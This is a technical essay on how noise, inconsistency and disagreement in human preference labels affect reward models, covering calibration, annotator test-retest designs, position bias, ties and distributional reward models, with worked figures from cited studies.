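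Reversing a fraction $f$ of labels at random still shrinks the preference that the model has to detect to $1-2f$ of its original size. Measuring it equally well then takes roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many labels, or about six times as many when $f$ is 30%. Noise therefore does much the same harm as shrinking the dataset. If each doubling of the dataset adds 1.1 points, reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of labels should subtract about 0.7, 1.6 or 2.9 points.

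Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran this experiment on HH-RLHF and measured losses of 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points, which are larger than the rough estimate but similar in scale. The scores changed much more. In the 86-million-parameter model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it halved at about 33%.

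*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical result for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. If the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters, error stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to one half. The gap between that flip rate and one half shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Less separated data need many more examples to tolerate the same noise.

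Calling reward models "robust to noise" can overstate how well they tolerate wrong labels. With 30% of labels reversed, models kept at least 92% of their peak accuracy on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its peak on HH-RLHF. If that peak was 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. Random replacement is milder than reversal because a random label is right half the time.

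Human errors aren't spread evenly over pairs, and uneven errors can do more damage. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on the pair, and the accuracy of all the standard methods fell sharply as flips increased. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Hesitant annotators wouldn't reverse every close pair, but they make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

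Accuracy is therefore a poor detector of noise, and a developer should look at the probabilities too. A model is well calibrated if responses to which it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. To measure this, show the two responses in random order, sort the pairs into bins by the predicted chance that the first one wins, and compare each bin's average prediction with the share that the first response actually won. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

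$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{share won}(B_m) - \text{average prediction}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of cases. The random order matters because if the first response were always the annotator's choice, the share won would be 100% in every bin, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated.

Low calibration error does not prove that the labels are clean. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise pulled its predictions towards 50%. A model that always answers 50% has no calibration error under this method. So the developer should also report how often the model makes confident predictions, for example those that give one response more than an 80% chance. In Wu's experiment,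 the share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% to almost none as the share of reversed labels rose to half.

Noise in the test labels can also hide the problem. If 30% of them are reversed too, a prediction of 66% is exactly right, and the main warning sign is a loss of 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit expected from guessing. Accuracy, loss and calibration are worth reporting separately. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tend to score well on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, but the correlation is imperfect.

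### Why a curve goes flat

Four common causes can produce the same flat line on single labels. Each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the ceiling | Compare accuracy with the ceiling and loss with the floor | Both are within the margin of error, and the consensus curve is flat too |
| The reward model is too small | Train a larger model on the same subsets | The larger model's curve still rises |
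| The prompts are repetitive | Spread the same number of labels over more prompts | Accuracy rises |
| The test set is noisy | Score the same models on the consensus set | The consensus curve still rises |

*AceMath* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, shows how a learning curve can stay nearly flat because the reward model is too small. On simple school problems, reward models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters improved steadily during training. On college-level problems, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion hardly did. A developer with only the small models might have concluded that the data held no more useful information.

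To test for repetition, the developer can compare 20,000 labels from 2,000 prompts with 20,000 labels from 20,000 prompts. The choice of responses matters too. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), researchers generated several responses to each prompt and paired the best with either a random one or the worst. With 16 responses per prompt, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with only two responses per prompt. Finding the best response was easy because an existing reward model served as the standard. With human annotators, the developer would need another method, and a bad one could introduce a new bias.

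The ceiling depends on how annotators work. Liu, Zeng and their team at Skywork added 12 million uncurated pairs from public datasets, and the resulting model was no better than the one they had started with. When they curated the data with AI judges guided by human labels, the model kept improving. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Annotators who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. Before concluding that more answers to a question would add no information, a developer should relabel a sample more carefully and retrain, because if the curve rises, the old labeling procedure was the limit.

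A flat curve can also mean that annotators want different things. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a reward model that accounted for each user's preferences kept improving with more data on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from many individuals. The curve also depends on the kind of question. In *WorldPM* (2025), models trained on about 15 million pairs from the StackExchange forums improved steadily on tests with definite answers, but their curves on subjective tests stayed flat.

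### A flat curve that hides progress

Suppose a developer has 40,000 labels. In 60% of the pairs, one response is obviously better. Annotators choose it 95% of the time, and the reward model gets 98% of these pairs right even when trained on the smallest subset of the labels. The other 40% are harder, such as two confident answers to a technical question, one of which contains a subtle mistake. Ordinary annotators choose the better answer only 55% of the time, but careful annotators who check the facts agree on which is better. As the training data grow, the model learns to recognise such mistakes, and its accuracy on the harder pairs rises from 60% to 66%, 72% and finally 78%.

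| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on the consensus set |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 76.3% | 82.8% |
| 10,000 | 76.6% | 85.2% |
| 20,000 | 76.8% | 87.6% |
| 40,000 | 77.0% | 90.0% |

The consensus curve rises by more than seven points, but the single-label curve rises by only 0.7, which is too little to distinguish from zero with a test set of 1,000 labels. On the harder pairs, ordinary annotators choose almost at random, so single labels barely reflect the model's progress there. A developer who saw only the single-label curve would have good reason to think the work was done, because the model is within two points of the 79% ceiling and already exceeds the annotators' 74.5% agreement with each other.

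A consensus set of 600 pairs would show the overall rise clearly. If the smallest and largest models disagree on 12% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The set would not reliably show each 2.4-point step, so the developer should judge the slope of the whole curve instead of the last two points. The set must also keep the difficult pairs, because the consensus curve will be flat too if the developer drops every pair that needed fact-checking or discussion.

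If accuracy rises on single labels but stays flat or falls on the consensus set, this suggests that the model is learning habits that ordinary annotators share but careful ones don't.

In this example the developer should keep collecting labels, but probably of a different kind. An ordinary label on one of the harder pairs provides less than 0.01 bits of information, so a few fact-checked labels on those pairs could be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

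## Asking the same annotators again

When annotators split 55 to 45 over two responses, they may each be choosing almost at random, or they may hold firm views that conflict. Asking the same annotators again can show which, by measuring self-agreement, the chance that an annotator gives the same pair the same label both times. Someone who chooses at random repeats a choice half the time, while someone with a firm view nearly always repeats it.

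### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have also faced this problem. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one year was a poor guide to their answer in another. Converse concluded that many of these answers were non-attitudes, from people with no real opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

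Converse's simplest model divided people into those who never change their answer and those who answer at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews must be answering at random, so their second answer should not help to predict their third. If they had really changed their minds, the two answers should match. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the data fitted the model almost perfectly. On the other questions, the fit was close enough to suggest that real changes of mind explained only a little of the switching.

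The same test works for preference labels, but it cannot distinguish between no preference and a weak one, and averaging repeated labels is useful only if there is a weak preference. For example, an annotator with 68% self-agreement may have no preference on 64% of pairs and a fixed one on the rest, or may choose the same response 80% of the time on every pair. As with different annotators, telling these cases apart takes four labels per pair. Those labels would split two against two on 24% of pairs in the first case and 15% in the second.

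Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of reporting one they already had. Ways of asking that should be equivalent then give different results. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the order of the options depends on the method. A constructed preference can look stable as long as the question stays the same, so developers may miss it if they repeat the question exactly but may detect it if they reword the question.

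### Designing the repeats

A developer can mix several kinds of check into ordinary labelling work:

| Check | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair after a delay | Guesses, weak preferences and slips | Annotators may remember their first choice |
| Same pair with the order swapped | A habit of favouring one position | Some labels would have changed anyway |
| Same pair with the question reworded | Preferences that depend on wording | The new wording may ask something different |
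| Two identical responses | Inattention and position habits | Annotators may learn to spot the trap |
| A "no preference" option | Absent preferences, without a repeat | Annotators may use it to skip hard pairs |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat, and showing the repeat in a different session where possible. In their most thorough design, the repeat comes one to two weeks later. One reason to wait is that annotators may remember their first choice. Another is that preferences can shift temporarily while people are making a decision. Simon (2008) found this in two experiments, where preferences returned to their starting point within a week in one and within 15 minutes in the other. A repeat after two minutes could catch the same temporary shift and make it look like a settled view. The developer should also hide the first choice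 and draw the repeats at random from all types of content, since repeating only difficult pairs would make annotators look erratic.

**Order.** An annotator with no preference who always picks the right-hand response will repeat their earlier choice every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is swapped. Keeping the order for half the repeats and swapping it for the other half reveals this habit. People may not notice it in themselves. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, recounted by Wu, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect on preference labels seems smaller. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a public preference dataset, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. Stronger models may have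 written more of the second responses, though, and repeating the comparisons in swapped order would have shown whether the difference came from position.

When a repeat rewords the question, it has to ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a variant of "Is this response helpful?", but they reject adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the effect of wording with ten annotators who rated the same items under different instructions. Agreement fell by about 0.07 on the kappa scale, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier study that it cites found a fall from 0.81 to 0.72. With two equally common labels, either drop amounts to about four percentage points of raw agreement. A developer should compare reworded repeats with exact ones to see how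 much of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used both repeated pairs and pairs of identical responses. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Repeated pairs came back in the opposite order after at least 12 other items. Annotators gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on whether they were judging overall similarity, meaning or form, and no rating moved by more than one point. Identical responses received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. In a preference task, identical pairs work as an attention check only if annotators can answer "no preference". If they must choose, neither choice is a mistake, although a lopsided split would still reveal a habit of favoring one position.

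Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, can declare a tie. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate is 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% across closely matched ones, so voters seem to use the option more when the models are similar, as one would expect. Asking annotators whether they have a preference is better than inferring it from equal ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were the same.

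Forcing a choice also distorts the reward model's scores, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for ties by making annotators need a clearer difference before they choose:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}, \qquad \theta \ge 1$$

Suppose annotators choose $A$ half the time, choose $B$ 10% of the time and otherwise have no preference. These rates correspond to $\theta = 3$ and a score gap of 1.10. If annotators have to choose, and those without a preference pick at random, $A$ wins 70% of the time and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of only 0.85. Discarding the ties instead overestimates the gap at 1.61.

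Having annotators explain their choices may be an unreliable substitute for asking them twice, even if it seems cheaper. Wu tested such explanations with 50 participants, who each judged 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants didn't point out the swap in 91% of these 200 cases. One had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

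The participants may still have had a preference. They could no longer see both responses, some may have been reluctant to object, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen. But a fluent reason is weak evidence of a preference. Wu also cites experiments in which people who were misled about an earlier choice later shifted towards the option they were told they had chosen, so reminding annotators of their first label could bias their second.

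### How many repeats are enough

To pin self-agreement $s$ to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{0.05^2}$$

repeats. That is 246 if self-agreement is 80% and 323 if it is 70%. Measuring the gap between repeats in the same order and swapped repeats just as precisely takes about 490 of each.

The formula assumes that the repeats are independent, but some annotators are more consistent than others. If each annotator contributes $k$ repeats and results from the same person have correlation $\rho$, the required number of repeats grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.05 and 20 repeats per person, the requirement rises from 246 repeats to 480, collected from 24 people. With five repeats per person, about 300 repeats from 60 people are enough. For a figure that describes the whole pool, it is therefore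 better to collect a few repeats from each of many annotators.

Judging individual annotators takes more repeats from each one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and say this is enough to estimate individual consistency reliably. That is optimistic, since with 20 repeats and a true self-agreement rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 points. Still, flagging anyone who repeats 13 or fewer of 20 choices would catch 94% of pure guessers, though it would also flag about 9% of annotators whose true self-agreement rate is 80%.

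Asking annotators to label some items again adds little to the cost. In one example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label. Having each of them repeat 5% of their items adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) ran such a test on comparisons much like those that train reward models. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal details. Ten of the participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

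When annotators judged the same pairs again, they preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The conditions should have favoured consistency, because people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

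With 75 repeats, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points, and wider if the ten people differed much from one another. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some annotators may have moved to the middle instead of switching sides. Ties made up 18% of the judgments kept from the main study. At that rate, someone answering at random would repeat a side only about 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences probably contain some information.

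The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for training and testing their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. Annotators' self-agreement limits accuracy even for a model that is told who is judging. Putting the self-agreement rate of 73.9% into the earlier formula gives an accuracy ceiling somewhere between roughly 74% and 85%, so the model may have been close to its limit or well short of it. Dropping the slight preferences made the test cleaner, but the resulting accuracy applies only to the comparisons people found easiest.

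### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences.

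By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, though both figures probably overstate how inconsistent annotators are.

In the main count for PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The 56% seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. The team matched that pool on prompts alone, but PRISM users often score several models' answers to one message and are supposed to give different answers different scores. Even in the smaller count, only 65 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts also had identical answers.

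The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the two prompts to get different scores in four of those pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asked for a much more graphic version. An annotator who sensibly rated the second 20 points higher would count towards the 37%.

The three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent are better evidence. For these pairs, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request worded differently. Differences above 30 points were more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). One researcher decided which prompts were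 equivalent, and a second opinion would help, because embeddings are a rough guide to meaning. Qiu and colleagues, using a different embedding model on pairs of responses, found a correlation of only 0.42 between embedding similarity and human judgements of similarity in meaning.

The strictest test kept only inconsistent cases where the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which the team sorted into four types:

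| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the question | 47, 1 |
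| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political opinion about insurrection | 63, 85 |

These percentages are shares of large inconsistencies, not of all ratings or preference labels, because the team had already set aside everyone who gave similar scores twice. The sorting also relied on judgement. The coders called an inconsistency a non-attitude when they could not imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores.

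Scores may also be less steady than comparisons. Someone who gives the "Hello" exchange 10 one day and 100 another might still prefer it to a rude reply every time. The exchange shows that a rating can be almost meaningless, but how often this is true of preference labels is unknown.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency without repeated ratings, by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than those above it.

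The ratio can penalise careful work, because a person who separates trivial privacy questions from serious ones looks less consistent than a person who rates everything to do with privacy as very harmful. In simulations that drew five annotators per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half could vote and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Randomly chosen halves would also change some verdicts, and without that comparison it is unclear how many changes to credit to consistency. A changed verdict is also not necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves the reward model.

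Inattention might account for much of the inconsistency. The researchers reply that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This is a fair response to the claim that a few careless people cause the whole problem, and the researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that would identify such people in advance. But it does not rule out lapses by careful people, who may read an attention check closely and skim a greeting.

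A richer noise model, the alternative raised earlier, might also account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree that it might, since an annotator who picks $A$ in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But they argue that inconsistency is associated with more lenient harm ratings, which standard noise models handle badly because they treat errors as symmetric. A model with a separate leniency parameter for each annotator could handle this. Their more convincing point is that a developer who prefers a noise model still needs repeated labels under varied conditions to fit one, because noise can't be measured from single labels.

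### Tired or distressed annotators

An annotator's answers might also drift over weeks of difficult work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain changes what annotators reward. They predict that strained annotators will favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation and that delay advice.

Averaging would not remove such a shift, because the bias is shared. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, who choose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. The pooled preference then moves by three points, however many labels the developer buys. Shared working conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels would provide about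 as much information as those of 48 independent people.

This is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and there are no results yet. The numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of strain on annotators comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. Datasets rarely record how annotators were feeling, so the plan infers it from time on task, gaps between judgments, and the share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work. If preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

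Repeating pairs would make a sharper test, because the pair stays the same while the annotator's condition changes. A developer could choose pairs in which one response offers comfort and the other practical advice, and have annotators judge each pair once at the start of a shift and once at the end. Half of the pairs would appear first at the end of one shift and again at the start of a later one. Ordinary wavering should produce about as many switches towards comfort as away from it. If strain matters in the way Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, end-of-shift labels should favour comfort more often than start-of-shift labels.

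### Consistent for the wrong reason

Annotators who agree very closely with their own earlier labels may be using a language model to do the work. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert reader with three families of models. Each divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, while the models' labels were consistent across runs. Shvets suggests treating human annotations that are too stable as possible machine output.

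Data from one reader of three myths is not enough to set a threshold, and models are not always consistent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, repeated runs with the same prompts had a kappa of 0.89, which fell to 0.39 when the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness. An unusually consistent annotator is worth checking, but may be a person with clear views rather than a model.

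Repeating questions cannot expose an annotator who misreads them in the same way every time. Suppose a developer wants to know which response would best help a user fix a broken boiler, but an annotator takes "helpful" to mean kind. The annotator picks the sympathetic response over the one with the correct instructions, and makes the same choice a month later, when the order is swapped, and when the question is reworded to ask which response "assists the user effectively". Given two identical responses, the annotator correctly answers "no preference". This annotator passes every test in the table, and so would one who always prefers the longer response.

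Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For their most thorough design, they recommend comparing groups of annotators statistically and interviewing 10 to 20 people about how they understand the criteria. Wu's participants readily defended choices they had not made, so interviewers should ask what "helpful" means before showing a pair, instead of asking afterwards why the annotator chose one response.

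## Sorting disagreement into mistakes, taste and unclear tasks

Two annotators may disagree about a pair because one of them made a mistake, they have different tastes, or they read the task differently. A developer can start to separate these causes by comparing how often annotators repeat their own choices when shown the same pairs again with how often they agree with each other on those pairs. If they repeat their own choices much more often, much of the disagreement comes from stable differences in taste or in how they read the task. If both rates are equally low, annotators are making mistakes, guessing or struggling with an unclear question.

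### Comparing the two rates

Suppose annotator $i$ picks the first response in a pair with probability $q_i$, independently each time. On that pair, self-agreement $S$ is the average of $q_i^2 + (1-q_i)^2$ over all annotators. Agreement $A$ is $\bar{q}^2 + (1-\bar{q})^2$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the $q_i$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$

The gap therefore measures how much annotators' leanings differ. Dividing it by $1-A$, the rate at which two annotators disagree, gives the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people.

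If self-agreement is 80% and agreement between annotators is 62%, two annotators disagree on 38% of pairs, but a single annotator asked twice gives conflicting answers on only 20%. The other 18 points, or 47% of the disagreement, come from stable differences between annotators. If self-agreement is 67% and agreement between annotators is 66%, stable differences account for one of the 34 points of disagreement, or about 3%, so asking a second person is almost the same as asking the first person again.

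Raters' agreement with themselves and with each other has to be measured on the same pairs, with the same wording. If raters repeat answers from memory, noise can look like taste. With 300 repeats and 300 shared pairs, the gap between the two rates has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. So even if self-agreement is measured at 67% and agreement between raters at 66%, stable differences between raters could still cause a quarter of the disagreement.

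Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured both rates on four language tasks. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items per task and labelled them again two weeks later. The team had picked items that earlier annotators disagreed about. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

| Task | Self-agreement | Agreement | Share of disagreement that is stable |
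|---|---|---|---|
| Is this message offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
| Does this phrase refer to anything? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 23% |

In every task, most of the disagreement between annotators was of the kind that also appears when the same person judges an item twice. The share of stable disagreement was largest in the logic task, which is supposed to have right answers, and smaller in the task about offence. One plausible reason is that some people consistently apply a stricter standard for what "follows", which would be a difference in how they read the task rather than in taste.

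Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two rates would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Two researchers labelled the items subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels agreed poorly (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47) and had no clear relation to the two rates. Comparing the rates can show how much disagreement is stable, but nobody has yet shown that it can identify the cause.

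In Qiu and colleagues' similarity ratings, an annotator's repeat ratings never differed by more than one point, but two different annotators differed by more than that in 16% to 22% of comparisons. This is a small example of stable differences between annotators.

A developer who has no repeated labels can look for leanings that recur across different pairs. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had each participant rate 30 emotional scenarios and measured how far each person's ratings departed from other people's. When the scenarios were split randomly into two halves, a person's departures in one half largely reappeared in the other. With preference labels, a developer can measure how much more often an annotator picks the longer response than other people judging the same pairs, and check whether the difference appears in both halves of the annotator's labels. With 200 labels per annotator,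 each half measures that annotator's rate of picking the longer response to within about ten percentage points.

Neither method can distinguish differences in taste from differences in how annotators read the question, as with the annotator who takes "helpful" to mean kind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that personalisation may suit people with different values, but people with different readings need a better question. To separate the two, the developer could give a random half of the annotators a definition of "helpful" with two or three examples, then have both halves label the same pairs. If agreement rises from 62% towards 80% in the half with the definition, annotators had been answering different questions. If it stays near 62%, taste is the better explanation.

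### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two datasets of real user requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each labelled by four annotators, who could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The team counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the team obtained and published the individual labels.

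A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In the held-out test sets, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Random slips could produce splits this often. If four annotators each flip 16% of their labels, at least one of them will dissent on half of all pairs. The case that the disagreement is meaningful therefore rests on what the team found when they read the pairs. They worked out ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset:

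| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A request to "pretend" to be a database server: describe one or imitate one? | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
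| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Designing a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two algorithms that do not solve the user's problem | 14% | 24% |

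The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The datasets differ most on safety and refusals, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these counts that individual preferences and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that annotator error explains a minority.

Three of the researchers tested the categories by coding 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, enough to support a claim like "length matters more than complexity" but not one that depends on a difference of a few points.

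A larger problem is that the team read only diverging pairs. Coders are likely to label a pair "length" when its two responses differ greatly in length, whether the annotators had firm tastes or couldn't decide. If 40% of unanimous pairs also differ noticeably in length, finding length in 38% of diverging ones would not help explain why people diverged. The missing comparison would come from having people code a sample of unanimous pairs alongside diverging ones, without knowing which are which. Annotators as a group also tend to favour longer answers, and that shared bias doesn't show up in a study of disagreement.

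### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model should be less confident when annotators disagree, whatever the cause, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence. They trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on the majority label for each pair. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. The average was 80% on diverging pairs and 82% on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The corresponding figures on HelpSteer2 were 75%, 72% and 73%.

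Taking the majority label discards information about how annotators split, so the team also trained on every individual label. The model's confidence on MultiPref fell to 67% for high-agreement pairs and 66% for diverging ones. Randomly flipping labels would have the same effect, whereas a model that had learned which pairs divide people would have lost confidence mainly on those pairs.

Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would miss something. A score gap of zero could mean that everyone finds the responses about equal, or that half the annotators love one and half love the other. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues built a distributional reward model, which gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single number. The difference between two responses then follows a bell curve:

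$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$, used only in training, is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the curve over each range gives the predicted share of annotators choosing that option, and training brings these shares close to the real ones.

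Suppose the two means are equal. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will declare a tie and 45% will call one response significantly better. A Bradley-Terry model would give each response a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

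The team ranked pairs as more contested when the gap between their means was smaller relative to their spreads. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, this ranking scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, while accuracy on individual preferences stayed at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best single-score model.

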